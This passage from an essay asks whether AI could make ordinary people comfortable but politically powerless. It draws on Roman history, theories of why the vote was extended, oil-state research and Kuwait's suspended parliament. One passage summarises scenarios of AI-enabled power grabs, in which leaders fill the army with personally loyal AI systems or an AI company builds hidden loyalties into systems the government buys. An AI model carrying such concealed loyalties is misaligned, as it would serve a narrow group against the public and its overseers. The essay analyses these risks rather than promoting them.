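None of this research can show what would happen if there were no jobs and everyone lived permanently on what they were given. The American and Finnish payments had an end date, so recipients had good reason to keep up their skills and contacts. Cherokee families and Alaskans could expect money for much longer, but not enough for most of them to live on. All the recipients also lived in societies where people still worked for a living.

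Experiments also miss any change that affects everybody at once, because a randomised trial compares people who received the money with people who did not, and both groups live under the same parties, unions and newspapers. If nobody had a job, unions would lose their members and parties would have to find other ways to recruit supporters. A teenager might never meet an adult who had been on strike. Such changes could affect people's political habits more than the cash itself.

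Turnout is also a poor measure of whether people have power. Voters in Hadshar's scenario still vote, but their votes no longer affect the important decisions. East Germany reported turnout of nearly 99 per cent in the local elections of May 1989, when people could only approve or reject a single list. An experiment that found no fall in voting under a basic income could therefore be correct and still provide little evidence about political disempowerment.

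The payers in these studies also made no political demands. The American non-profits did not ask recipients how they had voted, and Finnish recipients did not risk losing their €560 by joining a protest. Researchers could hardly run a trial that threatened people's livelihoods, but a state that provided nearly all of its citizens' income could make that threat. People might stay quiet out of fear, even if they were still interested in politics.

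## Why rulers have needed ordinary people, and what AI would change

Few past rulers could have threatened to cut off a whole population's income, because the rulers lived off that population's work. Premise 3 of the argument is that ordinary people's political influence comes from this dependence, and premise 4 is that AI would end the dependence.

Rulers have needed people to produce food and goods, pay taxes, fight in wars, and staff the offices that collect the taxes and enforce the laws. Charles Tilly, a historical sociologist, argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that European rulers had to bargain with their subjects for the men and money to fight wars, and conceded rights in the process. Kulveit and colleagues build on this work, adding that states in need of skilled workers and motivated soldiers had good reason to open schools and widen political rights. They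 also point out that governments rely on most people to pay taxes and obey the law without being forced, because no government could force everyone all the time, and even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police.

Some of these services give people much more leverage than others. Farmers or taxpayers have to refuse in large numbers, often for months, before it affects a ruler. Soldiers can bring down a government in a day by staying in their barracks. Justinian nearly lost his throne in 532 when his palace guards refused to fight for him.

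### The secession of the plebs

Romans told a story about ordinary people who won political power by walking away. In the early Republic, a creditor could seize a debtor who failed to pay and put him to work. According to Livy, many debtors were soldiers whose farms had gone to ruin while they were on campaign. In 494 BC, by the traditional date, the Senate refused to help them. The consuls then tried to keep the army under orders by sending it against another enemy. The soldiers marched instead to the Sacred Mount, about three miles from Rome, where they built a camp and stayed for several days without attacking anyone.

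Rome had hostile neighbours and could not do without its plebeian soldiers for long. The senators sent Menenius Agrippa to talk to them, and he told a fable about limbs that refused to feed the belly and starved as a result. The moral suited the Senate, but the settlement gave the plebs their own officers, the tribunes, who could protect a citizen against a magistrate. The plebs swore to kill anyone who harmed a tribune, so the office depended from the start on their willingness to act together.

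Livy doesn't mention debt relief in the settlement, but another historian, Dionysius of Halicarnassus, does. If Livy is right, the plebs came home no better off but with a lasting way to press for more. Gracchus and Clodius were both tribunes when they passed their grain laws. This is the reverse of trading power for bread, because the plebs gained the tribunate more than 350 years before the dole, and the office helped to bring the dole about.

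Livy wrote more than four centuries later, and the speeches and the fable are surely literary. Some historians doubt that this secession happened at all. But the tribunes certainly existed, and there is better evidence for a later secession, in about 287 BC. It ended with a law that made the plebeian assembly's decisions binding on all citizens.

By the time of Augustus, the plebs of the capital could no longer do this. Augustus kept a standing army of long-serving professionals. Few of them came from the city, and most of the legions were on distant frontiers, so a walkout to the Sacred Mount would not have deprived him of his army. He also took the tribunes' powers. The city's people lost the vote within a few decades of losing their military importance, which fits premise 4, though a single case cannot show that one caused the other. The soldiers whom emperors still needed did well. New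 emperors gave the imperial guard large cash gifts, and in AD 41 the guard chose Claudius as emperor.

### Why elites extended the vote

In nineteenth-century Europe, rich men who controlled parliaments gave the vote to poorer men who might tax them. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offered an explanation in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). Poor people usually find it too difficult and dangerous to organise a revolution, but a slump or a lost war occasionally gives them the chance. If the elite promise handouts to calm them, they have little reason to believe the promise, because the elite could take the handouts back once the crisis passes. The vote is more convincing because it gives poor people some control over taxes and spending even after they can no longer threaten a revolution.

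Earl Grey, the prime minister who got Britain's Reform Act of 1832 through Parliament, said he wanted to prevent the need for revolution. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015) that places close to the farm-labourer riots of 1830–31 were more likely to elect supporters of reform.

The theory also implies that if the threat of revolt never goes away, the elite can keep the vote to itself and rely on handouts, because people could punish a broken promise at once. Acemoglu and Robinson suggested that this happened in imperial Germany, where the government faced a strong socialist movement and introduced sickness, accident and old-age insurance but kept parliament weak. Rome under the emperors fits fairly well too, since a hungry crowd was always close to the palace. On this theory, people are most likely to be comfortable but voteless when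 they can cause trouble at any time, but if AI made them harmless, the elite would have no reason to offer them either handouts or votes.

In a rival account, *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue that the poor seldom drove these reforms. Merchants, manufacturers and professionals had grown rich under governments run by landed elites, and they wanted a say in parliament so that the state could not take their wealth. Ansell and Samuels found that countries were more likely to become democratic when income inequality was high, which they treat as a sign that new groups were gaining wealth, and less likely when a few people owned most of the land. If elites had mainly feared that poor voters would tax them, high income inequality should have made them more reluctant to democratize.

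British history gives some support to both accounts. Workers did much of the rioting before the 1832 Reform Act, but the Act gave the vote mainly to middle-class men with property. In 1867, after reform protesters had torn down the railings of Hyde Park, Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives extended the vote to many urban workers, partly to outmanoeuvre the Liberals. In 1918, with millions of men conscripted, Parliament dropped the property test for nearly all adult men and gave some women the vote.

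If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, AI would deprive ordinary people of the threat that won them the vote. Ansell and Samuels argue that ordinary people had less to do with winning it. If so, democracy's future may depend more on whether rival owners want protection from the state and from one another. These owners could get that protection without giving anyone else a vote, as the middle class did in 1832.

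### A worked illustration

A bargaining example with invented numbers shows how people could become richer while losing nearly all the leverage they get from their work.

Let *Y* be the economy's total output and *L* the share of it that people can withhold by refusing to cooperate. If they refuse, they can produce *b* on their own. Their cooperation therefore adds *LY* to output and costs them *b*, so an agreement creates a gain of *LY* − *b*. If people and owners split this gain equally, people receive

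*b* + (*LY* − *b*)/2.

Suppose that *Y* is 100, *L* is 0.6 and *b* is 10 in an economy that runs on human work. Cooperation adds 60, but people would have 10 without an agreement, so the gain from agreeing is 50. People get 10 plus half of that gain, or 35, and the owners get the other 65. If people refused, the owners would have only 40, so they would lose 25.

If AI raises *Y* to 1,000 and cuts *L* to 0.01 while *b* stays at 10, cooperation adds only 10. People could produce that much without the owners, so there is no gain to split. People get 10 and the owners get 990 whether or not the two groups cooperate.

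| | Human work | AI, no gift | AI, gift included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People receive | 35 | 10 | 50 |
| Owners keep | 65 | 990 | 950 |
| Owners have if people refuse to cooperate and receive nothing | 40 | 990 | 990 |

In the last column, the owners choose to give people 50 in total. People are richer than they were in the old economy, but their work secures only 10 of the 50. The other 40 depends on votes, law, the threat of revolt or the owners' goodwill. If the owners stopped paying it, they would be 40 better off, even if people went on strike.

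People could protect their income without keeping much of their old importance. With output at 1,000, an *L* of 0.06 would let them bargain for 35 again. Tabarrok (2026), in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, makes a similar point about wages. If AI raises yearly growth from 2 to 5 per cent for ten years, labour's share of income can fall from 60 to about 45 per cent and workers will still earn as much in total as they would have without AI. But the owners' income would then be about 84 per cent higher than without AI. If money buys political influence, workers could lose some of their influence even if their pay did not fall.

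The example assumes that people can act together as a single body, but real workers each have to trust that others will also refuse. It also keeps *b* fixed. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, leaving people with less to live on if they had to support themselves. People who owned useful machines or land would have a higher *b* and so more security.

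### How AI could end the need

Kulveit and colleagues think humans could lose influence without anyone planning it. Firms and governments adopt AI because it is cheaper or better, and those that insist on keeping people involved fall behind their competitors. Replacing people in one area then weakens their influence in others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying, and a government that no longer needs workers' taxes has less reason to resist those companies.

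Police and soldiers protect the public in two ways. A government cannot treat the population too badly if its soldiers come from that population, and individual soldiers can refuse orders. AI weapons and surveillance would weaken both protections, and might let a state stop a protest before it started. Law would change as well. Politicians might still pass laws, but rely on AI systems to advise them on what to pass, draft the text and explain what existing law means. Voters could then replace the politicians without affecting much of what the state did.

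Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, put more weight on the incentives of powerful people and organisations. They compare a state with AGI to one that neglects its citizens because its income comes from oil. Drago and Laine argue that once states and companies earn their income from AI, they no longer have an incentive to invest in ordinary people or care about them.

Drago and Laine describe how this could happen inside a large office-based company. In their hypothetical, set in 2030, an AI system does a junior employee's work faster and better for $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the employee costs. The company first hires fewer juniors. As the systems improve, it stops hiring juniors, dismisses those it has, and then dismisses managers from the lowest level up until only the top executives remain. In a few companies the board eventually replaces them too.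 Drago and Laine admit that regulation, union pressure, sceptical bosses or investors, high costs and a lack of competition could all delay this.

The main worry in *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier version of part of their argument, is that society as a whole would have less reason to look after human beings, while those already in power would be harder to remove. The argument is not meant as a complaint about unequal incomes, and "capital" includes factories and data centres as well as money.

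In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar says that anyone who wants to launch a coup, invade a country or run a company the size of Amazon today needs a great many people to cooperate, which limits what a small group can do alone. AI workers would remove that limit. They would also make it much easier to turn money into power. A billionaire today has to find people with the right skills who are willing to do the job, and very large organisations become hard to manage, whereas AI systems can be copied as fast as their owner can pay for the computers.

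Two of her examples are plots that depend on replacing people who might have refused to take part. In one, a head of state fills the government and army with AI systems trained to be loyal to him personally, and then cancels an election. In the other, the chief executive of an AI company builds hidden loyalties into systems that the government later buys.

These accounts differ over who would end up in control. Hadshar mostly imagines particular people taking power, such as the executives of one company. Drago and Laine expect existing states and companies to strengthen their control. Kulveit and colleagues allow for a world in which no human is really in charge, because institutions rely on AI systems that nobody can follow closely enough to direct. A population that depended on goodwill for its comfort would need someone in power who had that goodwill, and in this last case there might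 be no such person.

Soldiers and officials probably matter most here. A government that taxed AI companies and had no use for its citizens' work could still fall if its troops were human and refused to fire on a crowd. If a country automated its army first, people might lose that protection while most of them still had jobs.

### Customers, or a population to repress

Drago and Laine expect ordinary people to be neglected, Kulveit and colleagues think either comfort or hardship is possible, and Hadshar expects some redistribution in rich countries but fears starvation elsewhere. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, also predicts less redistribution once cheap AI labour removes a main reason for governing in the public's interest. But it adds that the world might be so rich that a tiny amount of redistribution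 and private charity would let poor people live very well. None of these writers doubts that an AI economy could feed everyone, but they disagree about whether those in power would want to.

Rich owners might pay for a universal basic income (UBI) out of a profit motive, because they need customers. The economist Gilles Saint-Paul examines this possibility in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (2025). He assumes that all political power belongs to "oligarchs", each of whom owns the best technology for making one product. In his model, consumers buy products in a fixed order, from necessities to luxuries, until their money runs out. Before AI, the oligarchs need skilled workers to run their businesses, and these workers form the middle class that buys the luxuries. When AI replaces them, all workers earn the same unskilled wage, and the makers of luxuries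 lose their market.

Suppose, for example, that everyone earns 10 from unskilled work, and that each product sells for 1 and costs an oligarch 0.5 to make. People then buy the ten most basic products. An oligarch who controls policy will choose the lowest tax on all the oligarchs' profits that funds a UBI large enough for people to buy his own product. The maker of the eighth product already sells to everybody, so he wants no UBI. The maker of the twelfth sells nothing unless people's income rises to 12, so he will set the tax at one third, which pays for a UBI of exactly 2. The maker of the fifteenth would want a tax of two thirds and a UBI of 5.

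If the state cannot collect that much tax, a luxury maker may prefer to restrict AI and keep the skilled workers in their jobs. Saint-Paul calls this policy "post-Fordism", after an economy in which well-paid workers buy mass-produced goods.

The result changes if the oligarchs compete to bribe or lobby a politician, because the policy that gives them the highest total profit then wins. Saint-Paul shows that this policy is to have no UBI. In the numerical example, a UBI of 2 increases sales but reduces the oligarchs' total profit after tax from 5 to 4. The maker of the twelfth product gains only because the others pay most of the cost. Makers of necessities get the policy they want because people will buy food from them even without a UBI.

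Of all these accounts, the version with a single powerful oligarch comes closest to comfortable disempowerment, because he needs people to have money but does not need their votes. This is a fragile basis for provision, because it depends on him prevailing over the other owners, and he would want people to have only enough income to buy his product. The model also has unskilled people doing all the physical work, so it does not describe full automation. An owner with AGI could use his machines to build whatever he wanted, without needing to sell anything to the public.

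Rulers may also provide for people because they fear revolt, but the same fear can lead them to use repression. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models a state that acts for the owners of capital. Automation raises the owners' share of income, and the growing inequality makes workers more likely to revolt. The state can limit automation, share some of the income, or use force to stop people organising. Repression lets owners automate further, which makes repression more useful. The state in the model therefore prefers repression unless the threat of revolt is quite weak or the country has very little capital. As capital builds up, the economy tends towards repression in the long run.

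Acemoglu's earlier work with Robinson explained why frightened elites might give people the vote. In the new model, automation makes owners less willing to do so, and in a democracy it makes them more willing to back a coup. The model is mathematical, and no country has yet automated enough to test it. Still, its result weakens the idea that rulers who fear the people will simply feed them. Augustus doubled the grain ration in a crisis, but he had no easy and reliable way to prevent a crowd from gathering.

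### Whether votes would still bind

One objection is that people in democracies would still have the vote. In *Inequality <> Democracy <> ASI*, a LessWrong post, frmsaul (2026) argues that they would use it. (ASI, artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than any human.) According to frmsaul, voters in liberal democracies put up with inequality because they believe it brings economic growth that benefits them. Elites have to keep persuading them of this, and help their case by giving many voters a stake in growth through retirement accounts and subsidised mortgages. When AI does all the work and decides where to invest, large fortunes will no longer encourage anyone to work harder or invest better. Voters would then notice that they gained nothing from inequality and vote against it.

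Acemoglu and Robinson's older theory supports this objection. In that theory, elites gave people the vote because it would still bind the rich after the threat of revolution had passed. If it bound them only while the poor were dangerous, it would have been little better than a promise of handouts. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) similarly argues that democratic institutions can continue to commit to peaceful redistribution and correct their own mistakes even after AI has transformed the economy. It notes that liberal societies have survived earlier predictions of crisis. Many of those societies also support large numbers of people without jobs, as Bruenig (2026) stresses in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*.

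Votes bind a government when ignoring them would do it too much harm. A president who cancels an election today risks strikes, unpaid taxes, resignations and soldiers who will not obey. AI could reduce all of these risks. frmsaul expects voters to turn against inequality once it stops bringing growth, but the same change would give the very rich their strongest reason yet to get rid of elections. The subtitle of frmsaul's post, "Pick two", allows for this outcome, since inequality and ASI could continue together without democracy. Dickens (2026) takes the pessimistic view in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* that people would keep their civil liberties only if whoever controlled ASI allowed it.

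That seems too strong for the early stages, when armies, courts and tax offices would still employ many people and perhaps no single group would control the most capable systems. Voters in that period could still pass laws about who may own or command AI, but they would have to see the danger while they could still act on it. Hadshar worries that events may move too fast for the public to follow, and that powerful groups may deliberately add to the confusion.

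AI could also help voters. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that citizens could use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements, which now takes time and expertise. Page also describes a darker possibility, modelled on the two-way television screens in George Orwell's *1984*, in which the state uses the same technology to watch its citizens. Better information would help people more where their votes still counted than where the government had stopped taking any notice of elections.

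### Landowners, managers and the owners of AI

Owning most of a country's wealth has not always been enough to keep power. A few thousand families held most of the land in nineteenth-century Britain and dominated both houses of Parliament. They then lost control of the Commons, and in 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to permanently block most laws. If landowners could not keep power, perhaps the owners of AI could not either.

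The landowners lost power to people who had other things to offer. Manufacturers made fortunes that did not depend on land, while factories, mines and eventually the army needed large numbers of people. From the 1870s, cheap grain from America also cut farm rents. Land became a smaller part of the economy, and its owners had never been able to run the country without other people's work. AI owners might decline in a similar way if some other resource became more valuable, or if rival owners turned on one another. But it is much harder to see how ordinary people could weaken them, as workers weakened the landowners, if AI did the work.

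Milanović and Gilman (2026), in *The End Of Upward Mobility*, describe how a more recent group, professional managers, rose by having skills that owners needed. In 1941 the American writer James Burnham predicted that managers would replace capitalists as the ruling class. Instead, they became capitalists themselves. Milanović and Gilman call the result "homoploutia", meaning that the same people earn top salaries and own a lot of capital. About 3 per cent of Americans are in the top tenth for all three of earnings from work, income from capital and total income. In Mexico, where rich owners and well-paid professionals are still mostly different people, the figure is below 1 per cent.

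This group includes many of the people whose refusal would matter most to a ruler, such as senior executives and lawyers. AI threatens their salaries but not necessarily their investments. An Italian translation of the essay, *La classe dominante ai tempi dell'intelligenza artificiale*, gives their average income from capital in 2022 as about $20,500 a person, or more than $80,000 for a family of four. About 60 per cent of American households have hardly any income from capital. Well-off professionals who lost their jobs to AI could therefore live on their investments, and might side with other owners rather than the majority. Their children could find it harder, because people who started without capital could no longer join the owning class through well-paid work.

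### Labour's position in late 2026

Employers still need nearly everybody who wants a job. Unemployment in the United States was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, which is low by historical standards. Low unemployment usually helps workers bargain, because an employer who loses them may struggle to find replacements.

If Drago and Laine are right about how companies will adopt AI, the first sign should be fewer openings for beginners. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, finds the evidence mixed. American employers may have slowed their hiring of young people in the jobs most exposed to AI, according to payroll data, but studies in Denmark and Australia found little evidence that AI caused similar trends there.

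Where companies have given AI to their workers, it has often made the least experienced more useful. Leigh reports that an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support staff by 15 per cent overall and by around 30 per cent among the less experienced and less skilled. With its help, staff with two months' experience did as well as others with six months'. This helps beginners but may weaken the position of experienced workers, whom employers can now replace more easily. Leigh expects owners of capital to gain the most, especially if a handful of companies control the leading AI models and can charge the rest of the economy for using them.

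American workers could still do enormous damage to the economy by stopping work together, because the country could not run for long without them. But they are poorly organised to do it. Only about one in ten belongs to a union, and many of the others have never been on strike.

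## Oil-rich states as a test of the argument

Rulers of several oil states have needed little work or tax from their citizens for half a century. In the richest of these states, around the Persian Gulf, most citizens live comfortably and have little or no say in government. That is close to the outcome that writers on AI fear, so the Gulf states should help show whether providing for citizens causes political disempowerment and how long this situation can last.

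### Rentier-state theory

In the early twentieth century, economists used the term "rentier state" for European countries that lent money abroad. Hussein Mahdavy gave it its current meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran, where he defined it as a state that receives substantial rents from "foreign individuals, concerns or governments". A rent is income well above the cost of production, as when oil sells for many times what it costs to pump. Hazem Beblawi added in *The Rentier State* (1987), which he edited with Giacomo Luciani, that the state receives the money directly and that only a few people help generate it, while everyone else distributes or spends it. Coffee-exporting countries do not usually qualify, because coffee takes many workers to grow and most of the income goes to private farmers and traders.

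Luciani concluded that a state funded by taxes has to bargain with the people who pay them. Oil revenue lets a state hand out money instead of collecting taxes, and people who pay no taxes are less likely to demand representation.

### Provision and force

Other scholars then applied the idea so broadly that it seemed to explain almost anything about the Middle East. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tried to make it testable by separating the ways oil might keep a government authoritarian.

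The best-known explanation of how oil wealth might hinder democracy is low taxation. People who pay little tax have less reason to ask how the government spends its money, and they can't put pressure on it by refusing to pay. Ross took this idea partly from the European history that Tilly studied, but he also quoted John Waterbury, who found little evidence for it in the Middle East, where heavy taxes had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but had not led to demands for democracy.

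Oil also pays for patronage, such as subsidies, housing and government jobs, which may weaken the demand for political change. Gulf citizens receive much of this patronage as a salary, but a government job that exists mainly to give somebody an income is closer to a handout than to ordinary pay.

A third use of the money is to stop people from forming groups that do not depend on the state. A government can do this through provision, such as winning businessmen over with contracts, or through force, such as shutting down their association. Kiren Chaudhry argued that Middle Eastern governments did both in the 1970s, destroying independent civil institutions and setting up others to serve their own purposes. Ruth First thought that Libya had no consistent policy of this kind, but that state companies left little room for an independent business class.

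A government with oil money can pay for more soldiers, police and informers to repress its citizens, even if they want democracy as much as anyone else. In the Republic of Congo, for example, the government used money from an oil boom in the 1990s to train a special presidential guard.

Ross's remaining explanation is that oil can make a country rich without changing the work its people do. Economic growth usually moves people into factories and skilled jobs, where they learn to organise and become harder to replace. Without this change, people in an oil-rich country never gain the bargaining power that workers elsewhere gained.

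### The statistical dispute

Ross tested these ideas on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He predicted each country's score on a ten-point democracy scale from its oil exports as a share of GDP five years earlier. He controlled for its income, the Muslim share of its population, whether it belonged to the OECD (a group of mostly rich industrial countries) and its earlier democracy score. He estimated that oil exports of about 45 per cent of GDP, as in Kuwait or Nigeria, would lower a country's score by roughly 1.5 points. As Beblawi's definition implies, exports of food and other farm products had no such effect.

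The evidence on how oil has this effect is weaker, and Ross called his results suggestive. When he added the share of government revenue from personal and corporate taxes to his model, the estimated effect of oil fell by 17 per cent, which suggests that low taxation explains some of it. Government consumption, which includes public salaries but not cash benefits, accounted for about 7 per cent, and military spending for about 6. These tests covered different sets of countries, so the figures cannot simply be added together, but they leave most of the effect unexplained.

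A footnote in the same paper mentions a bigger problem, which is that countries with oil also differ from others in their history, religion and neighbours. Researchers can account for lasting differences by using "fixed effects", which means comparing each country with itself at other times. When Ross did this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect. That may be due as much to the method as to oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was an oil-rich autocracy in every year he studied, so comparing it with itself could not show whether oil had kept it autocratic.

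Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo built on the same objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), using data going back to 1800. They examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals and compared each one's resource income with its democracy score over time. Only eight looked "cursed". In 19 the two rose together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They also found no curse in statistical models covering up to 163 countries.

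Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and objected to both parts of this. The country-by-country comparison has no control group. Suppose, with invented figures, that the average democracy score of oil states rises from 30 to 40 while that of other countries rises from 45 to 70. Someone who looks only at the oil states will see them becoming more democratic and conclude that oil did no harm. In the real data, both groups became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without much oil changed more and faster.

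Their other objection concerns timing. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and until the 1960s a few Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then took over the industry, and the typical government's share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974, according to one study cited in the paper. From 1940 to 1980, authoritarian oil producers became democratic about as often as other authoritarian countries. After 1980, those without significant oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it, and about five times as often if "significant" means $500 per person.

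The reply is convincing about the difference between the two periods, but less so about its size and cause. If the change came in 1980, an extra $2,600 or so of oil income per person lowers a country's score by one point out of 100 over five years. If it came in 1984, the same income lowers the score by 4.7 points. Ross's book *The Oil Curse* (2012) also places the change around 1980. Andersen and Ross admit that they cannot prove nationalisation was responsible, because they had no reliable data on when each country took control.

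Oil seems to do less harm to existing democracies. Wiens, Poast and Clark studied 166 countries from 1816 to 2006 and found that dependence on resource income made autocracies less likely to democratise, but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, compared 12 countries that discovered oil with weighted averages of similar countries that did not. Most of the 12 ended up less democratic than their comparison group, but oil did not harm democracy in those that were already highly democratic.

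Later research has not produced agreement. Ross (2015) reviewed the field and concluded that there was now robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, thought scholars were perhaps further from a consensus than a decade earlier. A newer objection is that "survivorship bias" can create a false link between oil and autocracy. PoliSciData's *Correcting the Resource Curse* summarises work on the Arabian Peninsula that supports this objection. If oil helped small monarchies remain separate states while neighbours without it became part of larger countries, a modern list will contain more oil-rich monarchies even if oil never stopped any country from becoming democratic.

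The latest studies also reach different conclusions. Paldam and Saadaoui (2025), in *Oil countries*, studied 18 OPEC members that were poor when they found oil and concluded that the wealth had mostly consolidated existing authoritarian rule. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, found that a huge oil discovery had not transformed politics in Guyana, where elections continue and the main weakness is the political elite's half-hearted commitment to democracy. *Africa's resource exports to China* (2025) found that African countries that sold more resources to China became more participatory.

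On balance, oil money has probably helped authoritarian governments survive since about 1980, but there is little evidence that it destroys established democracies. For the argument about AI, this better supports the claim that people can live comfortably without a vote for a long time than the claim that comfort leads people to lose their vote. But the statistics combine poor countries such as Nigeria with rich ones such as Kuwait, and they cannot show whether people stayed quiet because they were content or because they were afraid.

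### Why some oil rulers provide

Rulers with plenty of oil do not always share the wealth. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom *The Intelligence Curse* quotes, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s or earlier. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, most people remained extremely poor, and the president's small circle controlled the money.

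Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats each ruler faced. They argue that oil rulers keep the money unless they fear a revolt, in which case they build welfare states. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion in the southern province of Dhofar, which took until the mid-1970s to defeat. Omanis could not vote out their government, but some had recently shown that they would fight it. The sultan's position resembled that of Augustus, who doubled the grain ration when people in Rome talked of revolution.

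### Money and police in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia responded to the Arab uprisings of 2011 with both material benefits and force, and nobody can fully separate their effects. After protesters brought down the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, King Abdullah announced two spending packages worth about $130 billion. They included bonuses for public employees, unemployment benefits, half a million new homes and 60,000 jobs at the Interior Ministry, which runs the police. The ministry had banned demonstrations, and police filled the streets of Riyadh on 11 March, the date activists had set for a "day of rage". Hardly anyone protested in the city, although smaller protests continued among the Shia minority in the east.

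Events in neighbouring Bahrain suggest that money alone would not always have been enough to prevent unrest. In February 2011 the king gave every Bahraini family 1,000 dinars, about $2,650, and mass protests began three days later. They ended in March, when Bahraini forces cleared the protesters' camp after troops and police had arrived from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Bahrain was an unusually hard case, though, because its Sunni royal family rules a mostly Shia population and the country has less oil to share than its neighbours.

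Gulf rulers may also have a cheaper way to keep citizens out of politics than providing generous benefits. Gengler used surveys from Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar in a 2016 study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. He argued that governments there stir up distrust between communities and then present themselves as the only guarantee of safety. Frightened citizens stayed out of politics even as their benefits shrank. If he is right, the political quiet in the Gulf owes less to comfort and more to fear of other communities than visitors tend to assume.

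Saudi Arabia has since provided a test of the link between taxation and representation. It introduced a 5 per cent value-added tax (VAT) in 2018. In May 2020, during the pandemic and with oil prices low, it tripled the rate to 15 per cent and cut a cost-of-living allowance for citizens. No national elections followed. An article in Responsible Statecraft (2020) reports a survey experiment in which Gulf citizens had to choose between ways of balancing the budget. They were far more likely to choose VAT than cuts to government jobs or benefits. This fits Waterbury's doubts, but preferring VAT to those cuts does not necessarily mean agreeing to pay taxes without a vote.

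The new taxes have not ended Gulf governments' dependence on oil either. The Belfer Center, a Harvard research centre, points out that since 2016, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait have come to need a higher oil price to cover their imports and the money that foreigners send home.

### Kuwait's parliament

Kuwait is the most revealing Gulf case because its citizens had both wealth and an elected parliament with real powers. The National Assembly could question ministers in public and vote them out of office. In 2006 it voted to remove an emir who was too ill to rule.

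Before oil, Kuwait's ruling Sabah family depended on taxes and loans from local merchants. In 1938 the merchants used this position to win an elected council, which the emir closed within months. Oil money then ended the family's dependence on them. Jill Crystal argued in *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990) that the merchants gave up their claim to a share in decisions in return for a large share of the oil wealth. This is about the clearest example in the evidence of people exchanging political power for wealth, but the merchants were a small, rich group who already had power to exchange.

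Kuwaitis gained a parliament partly because their rulers needed them against Iraq. When Britain gave up its protectorate in 1961, Iraq claimed the country, and the emir had good reason to show that Kuwaitis wanted a state of their own. The constitution of 1962 created the National Assembly. Later emirs suspended it from 1976 to 1981 and again from 1986. After Iraq invaded in 1990, the royal family met opposition leaders in exile in Saudi Arabia and promised to restore the constitution, and voters elected a new Assembly in 1992. Kuwaitis were also well organised. Men met regularly to talk politics in *diwaniyas*, reception rooms in private houses that police were reluctant to raid, and tribes and Islamist groups could bring out large numbers of voters.

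Kuwaitis stayed politically active even when the state provided for them. Early in 2011 the government gave each citizen 1,000 dinars, then about $3,500, along with free basic food for more than a year. That November, protesters angry about corruption forced their way into the Assembly building, and the prime minister resigned within two weeks. This is fairly strong evidence against premise 5, since few populations had been as comfortable.

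But the same citizens could not protect the Assembly. On 10 May 2024, five weeks after an election, the emir, Sheikh Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. He blamed its members for interfering with and obstructing the government. Many Kuwaitis were tired of the Assembly after years of deadlock, and there was no large protest. The state could carry on without the Assembly because it did not depend on taxes that citizens might refuse to pay, and because foreigners did most of the work outside government. Citizens make up only about a third of the population, according to AGSI, a research institute in Washington.

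The Assembly was still closed in late 2026. *Kuwait* (Gulf Centre for Human Rights, 2026) reports that in September the country's highest appeal court sentenced five former members to between one and three years in prison, mostly over social media posts. Some of the posts criticised a rule that made everyone submit to fingerprint and face scans. Two of the five were abroad. The court also convicted 12 other former members without imposing a penalty, and three days later another court upheld an eight-year sentence against one of them.

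The government has also narrowed who could vote if elections returned. A decree-law of August 2026 bars naturalised Kuwaitis from voting or standing for parliament, according to the Arab Times' *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run* (2026). A separate campaign has withdrawn citizenship from thousands of people, as Euronews reported in *الكويت تشدد قانون الجنسية* (2026). Kuwait reserves most of its subsidies and government jobs for citizens, so a person who loses citizenship can lose an income and a home as well as a vote, which is the danger premise 6 describes.

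The constitution is still officially honoured. Al-Anba's *الذكرى الـ 64 لإقرار الدستور* (2026), an article marking the constitution's anniversary that November, calls it the social contract between the ruler and the people.

Kuwait's troubles may also have made democracy less attractive to its neighbours. Luciani, who helped found rentier-state theory, suggests this in a *Book Review* of Nimah Mazaheri's *Hydrocarbon Citizens*. He accepts that the Arab uprisings might have increased demand for democracy in oil states. But the region's only examples are "very partial democracies", in Iraq, Jordan and Kuwait, and he thinks they are "not especially appealing". Some Gulf citizens may therefore support their rulers because the alternatives they have seen look worse, which is much the same reason many Romans accepted Augustus.

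### Norway

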